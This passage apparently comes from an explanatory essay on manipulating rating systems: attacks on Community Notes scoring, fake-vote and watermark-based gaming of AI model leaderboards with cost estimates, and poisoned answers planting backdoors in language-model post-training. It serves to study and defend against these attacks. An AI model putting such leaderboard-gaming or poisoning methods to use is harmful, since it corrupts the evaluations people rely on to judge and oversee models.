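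Blocking a note is easier. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters always marked down notes that they considered helpful, only unhelpful notes were published. These raters did not need to coordinate. A group making up 5–20% of raters could also suppress notes with a particular slant by targeting them.

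The algorithm's filter removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. It caught most of the bad raters while they made up less than 10% of raters, but stopped working at about 12%, by which point they had shifted the consensus it used to judge them.

Many helpful notes went unpublished even when all the simulated raters were honest. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic pattern of ratings, it missed more than 40% in every condition Truong and colleagues tried, and more than 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. These rates depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that each note has a true level of helpfulness.

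The system publishes few notes. Truong and colleagues report that X had published 8.3% of submitted notes by January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours, and that Meta published about 6% under its version. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never had one shown to users.

One reason is a penalty in the fitting that pulls helpfulness towards zero until enough ratings arrive. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the effect of about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If each rating of a note is 0.5 higher than the model would otherwise predict for that rater, the note needs 36 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40. If a 37th person then rates it only 0.3 higher than predicted, that supportive rating lowers the note's score from 0.4003 to 0.398, which is below the threshold.

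Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had met all the main algorithm's conditions except the one for helpfulness. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Most would probably never get more, since 69% of those at least 180 days old had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the third day.

His alternative compares a new note with notes that X has published. It measures support, opposition and the number of raters in each camp, and limits the weight of any one rating. The rule publishes a note if it does at least as well on every measure as a set number of those published notes, and if an additional strongly hostile rating would not change the result. It also requires a minimum level of support and checks the note against rejected ones.

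In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 that X had not. Raters sampled from the general population judged these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. The replay used ratings from people who were not trying to exploit the new rule. Every published note can serve as a precedent, so an attacker who got several weakly supported notes published would make it easier for later ones to be published.

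X has also used a second scoring model since late 2025 to publish notes with fewer ratings, so the older figures may not describe the current system. Neither change stops a bloc from faking agreement between the camps, and Laprevotte cites research in which strategically placed accounts manipulated the algorithm this way. The approach also excludes some sincere minorities by design, because a correct note that only one camp finds helpful is unlikely to be published.

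### Changing how a leaderboard counts votes

Fleisig and colleagues adapt an idea from Nauru, which uses a version of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point, and the third a third of a point. Strategic voting and nomination seem to work much worse there than in Kiribati. For leaderboards, they rank the models by head-to-head results, then weight each win by 1/r, where r is the winning model's rank, or by a mixture of 1/r and the usual weight. The largest gain from adding copies of a model fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

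They suggest countering strategic prompting by sorting prompts into groups and weighting the groups equally. If a leaderboard has 40 languages, each would count for 2.5% of the score, and adding 10,000 Croatian prompts would not increase Croatian's share. This also gives speakers of less common languages more influence, but it makes the smallest groups the easiest to attack. In a language with 20 honest votes, 20 fake ones would make up half the votes and account for 1.25% of the whole score. In a pooled ranking with 100,000 honest votes, gaining the same share would take about 1,270 fake votes.

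### Making votes expensive

A site can make voting more expensive without judging anyone's opinions. Under the cost formula in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, attacking an undefended site costs little more than the $440 for the classifier (200 prompts at $2.20 each).

Suppose an attack takes 20,000 actions. If the site allows 50 actions per account and an account costs $5, the attacker needs 400 accounts, which cost $2,000. If the site also ignores repeated prompts, and the attacker has to train a classifier for each new one, training 20,000 classifiers at $2.20 each costs $44,000.

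A developer promoting its own model could pay far less, because it has easier ways to recognise its model's answers. It could record every answer the model gives through its commercial service and look for the same text on the leaderboard, or put a hidden watermark in the answers. These defences are therefore least effective against developers, who gain the most from a high rank.

Measures such as login requirements can also backfire if they drive honest voters away. If a login requirement halves honest voting, an attacker needs roughly half as many fake votes, so the attack becomes more expensive only if the price of each fake vote more than doubles.

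### Training without preferences

Developers can avoid false preferences altogether on tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* notes an exception when training is spread across many parties' computers, because an untrusted participant can submit poisoned answers. Fixed rules also don't protect the earlier stage of training on example answers. The study did not test whether rule-based training would remove a backdoor planted there.

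Discarding user feedback would also lose information that models cannot easily supply themselves. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real conversations. They asked two models to improve the criticised answers, with and without seeing the feedback. The larger model dealt with the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

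A stronger model acting as judge often missed these improvements. When only the revision made with feedback addressed the complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who replaced users with such a judge would often reward the wrong answer.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain because another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgements agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is firmer for errors the researchers planted, where the automatic judgements agreed well with human ones. On these planted errors, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

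Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test false complaints. These may be hard for a model to reject because it cannot always spot errors without help, which is also why sincere complaints are useful. On the planted errors, the larger model picked the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, but 72% of the time when it could fix it only with feedback.

They also used a model to exclude feedback that would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This removed 52% of the feedback. The filter makes sense for finding factual errors, but a chatbot trained only on what remained would learn little about tastes that most users do not share.
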